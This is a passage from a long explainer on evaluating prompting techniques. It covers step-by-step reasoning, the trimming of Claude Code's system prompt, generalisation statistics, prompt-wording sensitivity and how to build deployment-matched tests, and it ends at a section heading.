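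Many models reasoned even when told not to. Across 29 open-weight models, 43% of the GSM8K answers requested without reasoning ran past 16 tokens. A separate model classified 63% of a sample of these long answers as containing a step towards the solution, and most of the rest as only adding text such as a restatement of the question.

The strongest model tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, run with its built-in reasoning switched off. The table shows how many points the step-by-step request added to its accuracy. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains logic and language tasks.

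| Benchmark | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8.0 | 16.2 |

Written reasoning was still worth a lot to Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, but the instruction to do it was worth little. Ariel and colleagues connect the two gains with an approximation:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × (gain over forced answers),

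where w is the share of requested answers that run past 16 tokens. It assumes that long answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones and short answers as accurate as forced ones. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, w was 0.79, so the formula predicts a gain of about 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. As w approaches 1, the instruction's effect approaches zero, however useful the reasoning is.

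The assumption is only roughly true. Across the open-weight models on MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for step-by-step answers to the same questions. The formula also failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where reasoning adds little and an answer can be long because it is a long name.

The comparison also affects which models seem to benefit most from written reasoning. On MATH-500, the gain over forced answers rose by about 1.07 points for each extra point of a model's baseline accuracy, while the gain over requested answers rose by only 0.03. Stronger models therefore got more out of written reasoning, but the usual comparison with requested answers hid almost all of this because those models were already reasoning in the baseline.

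The rest of the prompt affects how much a model reasons without being asked. Every answer was long when the GSM8K prompt gave no instruction about showing working, and a third were still long when the prompt banned it under any circumstances. A step-by-step request should therefore add more in a product whose prompt allows only the final answer than in one that lets the model write freely, as long as the request overrides that restriction.

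Examples can suppress reasoning too. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions in the prompt with their answers but no working. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy fell by 5.7 points. When the researchers forced short answers with and without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The examples were useful, but they also stopped the models from reasoning. A technique that helped older models could therefore hurt newer ones by suppressing something only the newer ones have learned to do.

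The current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default, and users can no longer turn that reasoning off. A request to think step by step can only add to the reasoning these models already do. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, so their figures don't measure what the request adds in such cases.

### Elaborate methods against a newer model

Researchers also build methods that combine prompts with several model calls and other software. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined 35 such methods from a leading software engineering conference in 2026. For each method, they had a language model turn the paper describing it into a single prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than the original one. Sonnet had one attempt at each task and no tools.

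The single prompt beat the published method for 13 papers, lost to it for 13, and had mixed results for 9. The outcome depended on what the method contributed. These are four of the seven categories, and a paper can belong to more than one.

| What the published method added | Single prompt won | Mixed | Single prompt lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several candidate solutions to choose from | 3 | 0 | 0 |
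| A breakdown of the task into reasoning stages | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Project facts, such as how pieces of code depend on each other | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rules or procedures for a specialised field | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The pattern fits the idea that training can replace a prompt's instructions on how to work more easily than it can replace the information the prompt provides. A new model may plan better than its predecessor, but it still needs the prompt to explain how the files in an unfamiliar project fit together.

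However, Salsabil and colleagues changed the model and the method at the same time. They didn't run the published methods on Sonnet 4.6, so a method that lost to the single prompt might still improve the newer model's results. The newer model may also have done well partly because its training data included old benchmarks.

A second comparison held the model fixed. Salsabil and colleagues wrote two prompts for each paper, identical except that one also listed the paper's method as steps to follow. Adding the steps gave better results for 12 papers, worse results for 14 and mixed results for 9, and made the prompt 80% longer on average. The steps raised the score from 65.8 to 84.3 on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, but lowered it from 40 to 28 on a task about detecting a payment flaw in blockchain programs. The method for the blockchain task relies on program-analysis software that Sonnet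 couldn't run, so Sonnet had only a description of the procedure.

With so few papers and no significance tests, 12 against 14 is no evidence that the steps generally do harm. But it does show that a method's published success is a poor reason to add its steps to a newer model's prompt without testing them.

### Anthropic's cut to Claude Code's system prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Its staff had read transcripts of their own sessions and found contradictory instructions within a single request, such as one to leave documentation "as appropriate" and another not to add comments. The contradictions arose because the system prompt, skills and users' requests all included instructions about the same thing. Claude could usually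 work out what the user wanted, but it had to work through the conflict first.

The old system prompt told the model to write no comments by default, to keep any comment to one short line, and not to create planning documents unless the user asked. Anthropic says older models needed this because their comments were often wrong. But the rule didn't suit some users' preferences or complicated code that needs a longer explanation. The new prompt tells the model to write code like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

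Anthropic also dropped examples of how to use tools, because it found that they confined newer models to a narrow range of approaches. It now tries to design tools whose use is clear without examples. For instance, the to-do list tool allows each item to be pending, in progress or completed, and those options suggest how to use it.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said the team found instructions that were wrong about 10% of the time. One was to always verify changes to a user interface, which makes little sense when a user wants a quick text fix. Thariq Shihipar added that prohibitions strongly influence Claude and can confuse it when they conflict with a later request.

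In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar describes the cut as the latest of three stages. Early models needed short prompts with many examples and prohibitions. Prompts grew as models became better at understanding them, and are now shrinking again.

Anthropic's account doesn't show which of the deleted lines mattered. Most may have been redundant, or some may have helped while others did harm. Anthropic also moved some instructions instead of deleting them. Guidance on code review and verification went into skills that load when needed, and instructions for using tools now appear only in the tools' descriptions. The model can therefore still receive part of the removed 80%, so the cut doesn't cleanly test how the model performs without it.

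The account also covers only coding. Even within coding, an evaluation that checks whether a program works would not detect a change in its comments, which the old comment rule was meant to affect. Wu told Willison that the team is still building evaluations of behaviours that annoy users, such as stopping partway through a job to ask whether to continue, and that it doesn't have "complete confidence" that a given change to the system prompt improves the output. Anthropic published no scores or margins of error with its claim, and the evaluations that found no loss could have missed one.

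OpenAI gives its customers similar advice. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that old prompts often dictate every step because earlier models needed the help, and that this can narrow a newer model's search or make its answers mechanical. Willison also quotes OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.6, which reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests and cut costs by 33–67%. Those figures suggest that some of the removed text had been lowering scores, but they too come from coding and don't show which lines were responsible.

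Claude Code now uses a different system prompt for each model, and older models keep the full version. Anthropic hasn't published results for an older model with the short prompt, which would show whether the deleted instructions still help older models. Willison pointed out in the interview that relying on a model's judgement becomes a problem for products that send easier tasks to cheaper models. A prompt trimmed for Fable 5 may leave out instructions that the cheaper model still needs.

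## What it takes to show that a technique works in general

Anthropic and OpenAI reported that shorter prompts worked for their own models on their own coding tests. People who recommend a prompting technique usually make broader claims. The evidence that "politeness helps" may be one polite wording tested on two models with a few hundred exam questions, yet the claim sounds as if it applies to every model and every prompt.

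### What "works" leaves unsaid

A definite claim that a technique works has to specify the models, tasks, surrounding prompt, exact wording, measure of success and baseline, which is the prompt without the technique. Changing any of these can change the result.

Expert personas are instructions such as "you are an expert in biology", and whether they work depends on the task and the measure. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) covers six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, every version of the expert persona lowered accuracy. On MT-Bench, where another model grades open-ended answers out of ten, a long persona raised scores in five of eight categories, by up to 0.65. These experiments can therefore be cited either for or against using personas.

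A technique's measured effect can also depend on its wording. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports tests of emotional remarks added to factual questions. Encouraging remarks written by people raised accuracy by 2.2%, while those written by a language model raised it by 0.6%. The first gain is almost four times the second, though both are small enough to be chance.

### A few prompts are not all prompts

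The psychologist Herbert Clark described the underlying mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Suppose a researcher finds that people read a set of 20 nouns faster than a set of 20 verbs. Researchers at the time would check whether the difference was likely to hold for new people, then conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs in general. But the words are a sample too, and another 20 nouns and 20 verbs might give the opposite result. The usual statistics didn't account for that possibility.

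These researchers treated words as a fixed effect, as if the words in the study were the only ones that mattered. Their conclusion was about nouns and verbs in general, so they should have treated words as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger set. Tal Yarkoni argued in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) that researchers make the same mistake in much of psychology. One of his examples is a replication in which dozens of laboratories showed people the same video of a robbery. Having many participants made the result precise for that video, but researchers could still infer very little about other videos.

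In research on prompting, the prompts, tasks and models take the place of Clark's words. *Under Pressure* (2026) describes tests of emotional framing on a very small model, with 20 runs per condition. The model fully passed the visible tests in 1 run with a calm prompt and in 9 runs with a threatening one. The difference would be significant (p ≈ 0.008) if the 20 runs in each condition were independent cases, but they are five runs of each of four tasks. If the threat happened to help on two of the four, the extra runs provide almost no evidence about whether it would help on a fifth.

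The measured effect of a technique in one context has three parts:

measured effect = average effect over all contexts + this context's deviation from the average + chance error.

Using more questions or more runs reduces only the chance error. A researcher has to test the technique in several contexts to learn how much its effect varies between them.

### The average effect and the effect in the next context

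Suppose a researcher measures a technique in ten different contexts and gets these invented effects, in percentage points: −4, −1, 0, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5, 7, 10 and 12. The mean is +4 and the standard deviation is 5. Two different intervals follow from these numbers (2.26 is the standard multiplier for a 95% interval with ten observations):

confidence interval for the mean: 4 ± 2.26 × 5 / √10, or about +0.4 to +7.6

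prediction interval for a new context: 4 ± 2.26 × 5 × √(1 + 1/10), or about −7.9 to +15.9

The confidence interval for the technique's average effect over all contexts of this kind excludes zero, so the researcher can report a statistically significant benefit. The prediction interval covers the effect in a single new context, such as the product of a developer who reads the paper. It extends from a serious loss to a very large gain, and the technique has a little under a one in four chance of doing harm in that product.

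Testing more contexts barely helps the developer. With 1,000 contexts and the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to about 3.7 to 4.3, but the prediction interval would still run from about −5.8 to +13.8. A company that uses the technique in hundreds of products can rely on the average, but a developer with one product needs to measure the effect in that product or use a technique whose effect varies little.

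Both intervals are valid only if the ten contexts resemble a random sample of the contexts the claim is about. If all ten are short benchmark prompts, neither interval applies to a product with 20,000 tokens of instructions. The prediction interval also requires the effects to roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to confirm from ten numbers.

Chance error makes contexts look more different than they are. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 5 points between contexts, and each has a standard error of 2 points, as in a test with about 1,000 questions per score, the true standard deviation is about √(25 − 4), or 4.6. With much smaller tests, chance could account for the entire spread.

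### The same calculation on real data

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared several techniques on GPT-4o mini, using 200 test questions from each of six datasets. In one technique, a search system picked the five solved examples most similar to each question from a pool of 300 and added them to the question. In another, a model rewrote the instructions in up to three rounds after seeing which practice questions it had got wrong.

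| Accuracy (%) | Plain prompt | With retrieved examples | With optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 54.5 | 66.0 | 53.0 |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0 | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| Following directions | 66.5 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 90.0 | 87.5 | 89.5 |
| Social situations | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Fact checking | 80.5 | 86.5 | 79.5 |
| **Average** | **74.5** | **78.3** | **74.0** |

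Retrieved examples had the highest average of the ten configurations tested, with a mean effect of +3.8 points and a standard deviation of 5.4 across the six datasets. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is −1.8 to +9.5, and the prediction interval for a seventh dataset is −11 to +19. Part of this spread is chance, because each dataset has only 200 questions, and picking the best of ten configurations biases the mean upward. Even so, the highest average is a poor guide to how well the technique will work on the next task.

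Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best configurations on any dataset they tested. This is limited evidence about whether the techniques differ, because the top two configurations can use the same one. On the mathematics questions, for instance, the runner-up was the same technique with a smaller pool of examples, so the test did not compare retrieved examples with the plain prompt.

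The plain prompt averaged 74.5%, while the optimised instructions averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on how many practice questions the optimiser had. Krazius and colleagues optimised the instructions separately for each dataset, so the study can't show whether a prompt tuned on one dataset would work on another. Their optimisation procedure, limited to three rounds on one small model, produced no average gain.

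### "Please" and "I order you"

A technique's effect can also vary from one question to the next. In the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested four prompt wordings on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions with four options each, and asked each question 100 times with each wording.

Two of the wordings began "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "Please" on one question, and 63 points more often with "I order you" on another. Over the whole set, the differences largely cancelled. The share of questions that GPT-4o usually got right was 4.0 points higher with "I order you", which is not significant (p = 0.065). The share that GPT-4o mini usually got right was 6.6 points higher with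 "Please" (p = 0.006). The second result is the only significant one for politeness, and it comes from a table of 36 comparisons. If none of the wordings had any effect and the comparisons were independent, a p-value that low would still appear somewhere in the table about one time in five.

The 61- and 63-point differences are the extremes of 198 comparisons, and Meincke and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 100 runs per wording, chance alone would typically make the largest of 198 differences about 20 points, so it can't explain a difference of 60. The report lists the ten largest differences in each direction, and 17 of those 20 remain statistically significant after a strict correction for 198 comparisons. This calculation treats the 100 runs as independent, and the uncertainty would be larger if runs close together in time tended to agree.

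The swings on single questions are therefore probably real, but politeness may not be their cause. The experiment used only one polite wording and one commanding wording, and any two wordings might produce similar swings on questions where the model is unsure. To attribute the difference to politeness, a researcher would need many wordings of each kind, for the same reason that Clark's researcher needed more nouns and verbs. Developers can't exploit the swings either, because nobody knows in advance which wording will work better for which question.

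The report also shows how much the choice of measure matters. The standard GPQA prompt tells the model to write "The correct answer is" followed by its choice. The table shows the effect of that instruction under three criteria for counting a question as correct.

| Standard for a correct question | GPT-4o (points) | GPT-4o mini (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all 100 runs | +8.6 | +12.1 |
| Right in at least 90 | +5.6 | +10.1 |
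| Right in at least 51 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that formatting is consistently important, but by the majority standard it made no significant difference. The formatting instruction may make the models more consistent without enabling them to answer more questions, or it may only make their answers easier for a program to read. If 1% of a model's answers were unreadable, a question it always got right would have only a 37% chance of being scored correct all 100 times.

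### Personas, threats and tips

Later reports from the Wharton group tested other popular advice. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you – but will you care?* (2025) found that threats and promised tips generally had no significant effect on benchmark accuracy, although they again raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others. *Playing Pretend* (2025) found that expert personas generally did not improve accuracy on difficult factual questions. Another report in the series covers asking a model to work step by step.

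All of these reports rely mainly on hard exam questions in short prompts, so evidence from other teams and other tasks is useful. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people try, such as counting the zeros in a table. Promising the models money for each correct answer had no detectable effect. But on four of the tasks, the models averaged between 90% and 100% without the promise, so they had little room to improve.

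*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the kind of persona, an expert persona either helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved significantly on 37% of the tasks when the persona matched the question's field fairly closely. With very specialised personas, Gemma-2-27B got significantly worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Results this different mean that an average over the models would not describe either one accurately.

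Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour. These lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure is for the most harmful detail in a set, and the worst result in a set would tend to show a drop even if no detail had any effect. Chance could hardly produce a 30-point drop on tasks with hundreds of questions, but the figure doesn't show how much a typical name lowers accuracy.

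### Weak baselines and selective reporting

A technique's measured effect depends on the baseline as much as on the technique. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Some didn't test a prompt without a persona, so they could not show whether personas helped. Fifteen of the 21 tested only OpenAI's models, often without specifying which model.

Even a proper baseline is just one prompt. Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, put remarks such as "You are highly intelligent" and "This will be fun!" into the system prompt and gave three models questions from GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark. They tried 60 combinations, one of which was blank. These are the numbers of correct answers to 100 questions when the models also reasoned step by step:

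| Model | Blank system prompt | Average of the 60 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 40.3 | 35–44 |
| Llama2-13B | 47 | 45.4 | 41–49 |
| Llama2-70B | 63 | 66.2 | 62–70 |

For Mistral-7B, no combination of positive-thinking remarks did worse than the blank prompt, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every comparison uses the same blank-prompt score of 35. If a blank system prompt happens to suit this model badly, almost any text would look helpful. On Llama2-13B, the same remarks did slightly worse than the blank prompt on average. Battle and Gollapudi concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend".

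A baseline can also be too demanding. Meincke and colleagues compare their models with random guessing, which is right 25% of the time on a question with four options. They report that neither model did significantly better than 25% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all 100 runs. But random guessing would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row, so the baseline for that standard should be close to zero.

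For a developer, the relevant baseline is the prompt already in use, not an empty one.

Selective reporting can make a useless technique look effective. Suppose a researcher tries 20 useless wordings, and each measured effect has a standard error of 2 points. The best of the 20 will typically show a gain of almost 4 points. If the researcher publishes only that one, readers cannot know about the other 19. Model developers can also leave out inconvenient variation. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) noted that the documents announcing the most widely used models often contained no analysis of how much scores depend on the prompt's wording.

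### Prompts tuned to the test

A prompt can also overfit the examples used to adjust it. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, calls the everyday version "manual overfitting", in which a developer tries a prompt on a handful of inputs, fixes whatever goes wrong and stops when the outputs all look right. The developer has then learned little about how the prompt performs on other inputs. The remedy is to test it on a held-out set, meaning examples that played no part in choosing the prompt.

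Battle and Gollapudi's study shows why prompts should be judged by their scores on held-out questions. They also had each model optimise its own prompt on 100 practice questions, then averaged the scores on those and the 100 evaluation questions. By that average, the optimised prompts beat the best positive remarks on all three models, but the optimiser had already used half of the questions. On the evaluation questions alone, the optimised prompts scored 39, 46 and 60, compared with 35, 47 and 63 for the blank system prompt, so they appeared to help on only one model.

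The best positive remarks did much worse on the practice questions, which were not used to select them. For Llama2-70B, the score fell from 70 on the evaluation questions to 39 on the practice questions. Selection can explain only a little of this fall, because the average combination scored 66 on the evaluation questions, just four points below the best. The comparison leaves out the blank prompt's score on the practice questions, so it doesn't show whether the remarks helped less there. They may have helped equally on both sets.

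Testing a prompt on held-out questions can show whether it works beyond its practice questions, but not why it works. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts unrelated to the task. A model wrote 24 candidates in the style of secret rituals, night watches and sealed archives, and a filter rejected any that mentioned the subject or gave advice on solving problems. They kept the five best, had the model write variations, and repeated this for three rounds. They then picked a winner on a second set of questions and tested it on a third.

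On unseen questions, the winning irrelevant prompts averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks with Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models. The step-by-step request averaged 59.8%, and prompts from an optimiser that was free to describe the task averaged 68.0%. On the smallest model, the step-by-step request did slightly better than the irrelevant prompts. On GPQA, prompts made mostly of gibberish worked about as well as coherent ones.

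If a search through irrelevant text can add 13 points, a similar gain from a sensible-sounding instruction is weak evidence that the instruction works for the reason its author gives. The author may have tried a few dozen wordings and kept one that happened to suit the model. A fair control would be an equally long search through irrelevant text.

### Whether tuned prompts carry over

Batorski and colleagues also took prompts found on one benchmark and tested them on others. The table shows the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, with prompts found on three benchmarks. MedQA contains multiple-choice medical questions.

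| Accuracy on (%) | Prompt found on GSM8K | Prompt found on MATH-500 | Prompt found on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.7 | 84.8 | 14.2 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 38.7 | 13.3 |
| MedQA | 37.2 | 42.4 | 49.0 |

Prompts transferred well between the two mathematics benchmarks and badly between mathematics and medicine. The fall to 14.2% probably exaggerates the problem, because each prompt also specified how to write the final answer. A rule that suits multiple-choice questions would make a model answer an arithmetic problem with a letter. On the smallest model, the medical prompt scored 0.13% on GSM8K, which is hard to explain as poor reasoning. The fall from 49.0% to 37.2% on the medical questions is a better indication of how much performance drops when a prompt is used in a different field.

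Prompts also worked less well on models other than the one they were found for. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 37.8% with the prompt found for OLMo and 53.2% with a prompt found for the smallest model itself.

Tuning a prompt on many tasks makes it more general. In *SPRIG*, Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2026) built system prompts from a pool of 9,000 short instructions and kept the combinations that scored best across 42 benchmarks. For three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, a single system prompt improved scores by about 10% over a blank one, nearly as much as a separate prompt tuned for each task. The test questions were new but came from the same 42 benchmarks. A harder test used five benchmarks in other languages, which had played no part in the search, and the English system prompts significantly improved scores on four of them.

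The gains did not carry over nearly as well to other models. On a different model of similar size, much of the improvement disappeared. On larger models from the same families, with about 70 to 120 billion parameters, neither the system prompts nor the task prompts helped significantly alone, and the two together added 1.6%. A prompt can work across many tasks and still be specific to the model it was tuned on. The 42 benchmarks covered many tasks, but the search for each prompt used only one model.

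### Is sensitivity to wording a grading error?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that models are much less sensitive to wording than researchers believe, and that crude grading creates most of the apparent variation. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 paraphrased prompt templates and graded the results in two ways. The usual method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, without reading the answer it writes. The alternative gave a judge model the correct answer and had it decide whether the response meant the same thing.

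On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the usual method put Gemma-2's accuracy anywhere from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with that method and half a point with the judge. The ranking of the models also became stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

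A model judge that graded too generously could have hidden real differences, but human graders closely agreed with it. On competition mathematics, a program that recognised equivalent expressions also gave almost the same results as the judge. Studies that report huge swings from trivial rewording therefore deserve suspicion if they rely on rigid answer matching.

The argument is convincing about average scores but doesn't extend to single questions. Human graders judged whether the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark were right under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same for every paraphrase on only 52% of the GPQA questions, compared with 68% for competition mathematics and 73% overall. The averages stay stable because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, as they largely did for "Please" and "I order you", but this doesn't help a user who asks only one question.

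The remaining variation in the averages can still matter for small effects. With the judge, the standard deviation across templates on ARC-Challenge was about 1 point for Llama-3.1. Two paraphrases chosen at random would then typically differ by about 1.4 points, so rewording alone could explain a gain of 1 or 2 points when a researcher compares one wording of a technique with one wording of the baseline.

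Lenient grading is also wrong for some products. If a program has to read the model's output, a correct answer in the wrong format fails, and a prompt wording that causes such failures is worse. A test for that product should grade responses as strictly as the program does.

Finally, Hua and colleagues varied the wording of the same request in a short prompt, without adding a technique, a long system prompt or earlier conversation. Their low standard deviations therefore apply to paraphrases, and a technique's effect could still vary widely from one deployed context to another.

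## How to reproduce deployed conditions in a test

A developer who wants to know how a technique affects one product needs a deployment-matched test, which uses that product's context, inputs, model and settings. Copying the system prompt alone does not make the API behave like the product, at least for the big chat products, whose prompts circulate online in unofficial copies. The system prompt is the obvious part to copy because it is a single block of text that the developer already has.

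### The same questions through the API and the chat product

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to the API and to the matching chat website. They tested seven systems: two ChatGPT models, three Claude models, and Gemini 3 Flash in two modes. The questions came from nine benchmarks, including six general ones, which the researchers cut down to 858 informative questions, and two covering social bias and expert knowledge, with 200 questions each.

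The ninth measured sycophancy, here the tendency to side with whoever is asking, using 100 pairs of posts about personal conflicts. In one post, the writer had done nothing wrong. The other told the story from the opposite perspective, so the writer was at fault. A model failed if it cleared the writer both times.

Wang and colleagues ran every question five times between March and May 2026. They opened a new chat for each question and switched off memory, as well as web search and other tools where they could. They submitted the API and chat versions of each question within seconds of each other, so a model update was unlikely to affect only one of them. The same program graded both sets of answers.

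Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the API than in the chat product, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in the chat product, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. They were also less consistent there, with two runs of a question getting the same verdict 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API. For comparison, switching from GPT 5.3 Instant to GPT 5.4 Instant through the API raised or lowered a benchmark score by 4.5 points on average.

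The gap varied a lot between systems and benchmarks. Of the 63 combinations, 42 showed a significant difference, 40 of them in the API's favour. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the sycophancy pairs through the API and 44.2% in the chat product. Sycophancy had by far the largest gap of the nine benchmarks, and without it the average gap would be about 2.4 points.

The systems' rankings also changed. The rank correlation between API and chat scores averaged 0.52, ranging from 0.07 on GSM8K to 0.96 on two other benchmarks. On GSM8K, all seven systems scored between 97.9% and 99.1% through the API, so tiny score changes can reorder them. The order might also differ between two batches of API runs, so the 0.52 average probably overstates how much the chat product itself changes the rankings.

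### Whether copying the system prompt is enough

For five of the systems, Wang and colleagues repeated the API test with an unofficial copy of the chat product's system prompt before each question. Adding the copy lowered the API's agreement between runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was no longer significantly different from the chat product's 94.8%.

On average, the copied prompts did not bring accuracy any closer. The mean absolute gap, which counts differences in either direction, was 6.5 points without them and 6.4 with them. The paper's table of results by system and benchmark gives smaller averages, about 3.8 points without the copied prompts and 4.2 with them, so the 6.5 and 6.4 figures may average over something finer, such as single runs.

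But they changed many scores, as these selected results show. A higher sycophancy score means less sycophancy. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, and in HellaSwag, it chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene.

| Score (%) | API | API with copied prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, sycophancy | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
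| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0 | 92.6 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3 | 63.0 | 91.3 |

In the first row, the API with the copied prompt scored almost the same as the product. In the last row, the copied prompt lowered the API's score by 25 points, although the product scored slightly higher than the plain API. The copied prompt moved the API's score towards the product's in 28 of the 45 combinations and away from it in the other 17. A tester who checked only one or two benchmarks could easily have concluded that the copy worked.

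The API's other settings didn't explain the gap either. Changing sampling settings, such as temperature, didn't significantly affect accuracy in any of eight tests, and the amount of reasoning mattered in one of eight.

The study doesn't identify the cause of the gap. Providers don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in a chat product, so some of the difference may come from comparing two different models. The copied prompts may also have been incomplete or out of date. The results therefore show that an outsider can't rebuild a chat product from a circulating prompt, but they don't show what a correct copy of the prompt would do.

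Wang and colleagues also measured only the overall gap in results between the API and the chat product. They did not compare a prompting technique's effect in the two.

A company testing its own product has a big advantage over Wang and colleagues because its harness can save the complete request it sends to the model. Reusing that request is safer than reassembling it from parts. The software around the model also has to match the deployed system, as OpenAI found in its tests built from production traffic.

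### Deciding what the test is for

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service assistant that can look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds. Its developers are considering a system prompt instruction that tells it to repeat any order change to the customer and wait for a yes before making it.

Testers should first write down the decision the test will inform, including how large a benefit would justify the drawbacks. For example, a shop might decide to have its assistant confirm changes with customers if the instruction prevents at least a quarter of wrong changes and adds no more than one message to the average conversation. Showing that the assistant obeys the instruction wouldn't be enough to make this decision, because customers could approve a wrong change without reading it.

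The decision also determines what the test should copy. This instruction takes effect just before a tool call, after the customer has explained what they want, so the test needs whole conversations and order tools that work, but not the website's page layout. If the shop were choosing a greeting instead, the first message might be enough.

### Freezing the system

The developers then fix everything except the instruction:

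- the exact model version, reasoning effort, temperature and output limit
- the system prompt and tool definitions, word for word as the harness sends them
- the help pages and saved customer notes that the assistant can read
- the rules for how much earlier conversation the harness keeps and when it summarises it

The model's API name needs care, because a name ending in "latest" can start pointing to a new model halfway through a test. Wang and colleagues used one such name in their study and another that ended in a date.

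Testers can easily overlook how much conversation history the model sees. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that the rule for selecting this history is part of the experimental treatment, so researchers should document it. It recommends holding the final message fixed and comparing three versions: the full conversation, only the user's messages, and the final message alone. Comparing the last two shows how much the user's earlier messages matter, and the full conversation adds the assistant's. A shop customer who writes "yes, the second one" is relying on the assistant's previous message, so a test that keeps only user messages makes the request meaningless.

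The developers should also save these details with every result. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that records the model version, prompt template and tool use, among other things, so that its operators can trace each score to the exact prompt that produced it. Without this record, the developers can't tell a month later whether a score changed because of the new instruction or an edited help page.

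### Sampling real inputs

Test inputs should come from real conversations, because developers tend to write more clearly than customers do. Sampling whole conversations is better than sampling single messages, which would come mostly from long conversations. Long conversations tend to differ from short ones in task difficulty and user behavior.

A random sample will contain few of the cases that cost the most. Suppose 1% of the shop's conversations involve a refund of more than $500. A random sample of 500 would contain about five of them, too few to reliably measure how well the prompt handles large refunds. The developers can instead sample 300 ordinary conversations and 200 large refunds, then weight the results by each group's real share of traffic.

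| Invented figures | Share of traffic | Conversations tested | Wrong changes | Cost of each | Average cost per conversation, over all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 300 | 9 (3%) | $10 | $0.30 |
| Large refund | 1% | 200 | 24 (12%) | $600 | $0.72 |

The right estimate of the product's error rate is the weighted rate, 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 12%, or about 3.1%. Pooling the two groups would give 33 errors in 500, or 6.6%. Large refunds account for about 70% of the cost, so an instruction that prevented errors only in large refunds would greatly reduce the cost, even though it would look almost useless if judged by the average error rate.

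Finding no errors in a test of rare cases doesn't rule them out. If n independent conversations contain no errors, the upper limit of a 95% interval for the true error rate is about 3/n. For 200 large refunds with no errors, that limit is 1.5%, so a shop that handles 1,000 such refunds a month could still get 15 of them wrong.

The developers should also hold these conversations out while writing the instruction. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chat models in live products, kept the live conversations sampled for evaluation completely separate from those used for training.

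### Replaying logged conversations

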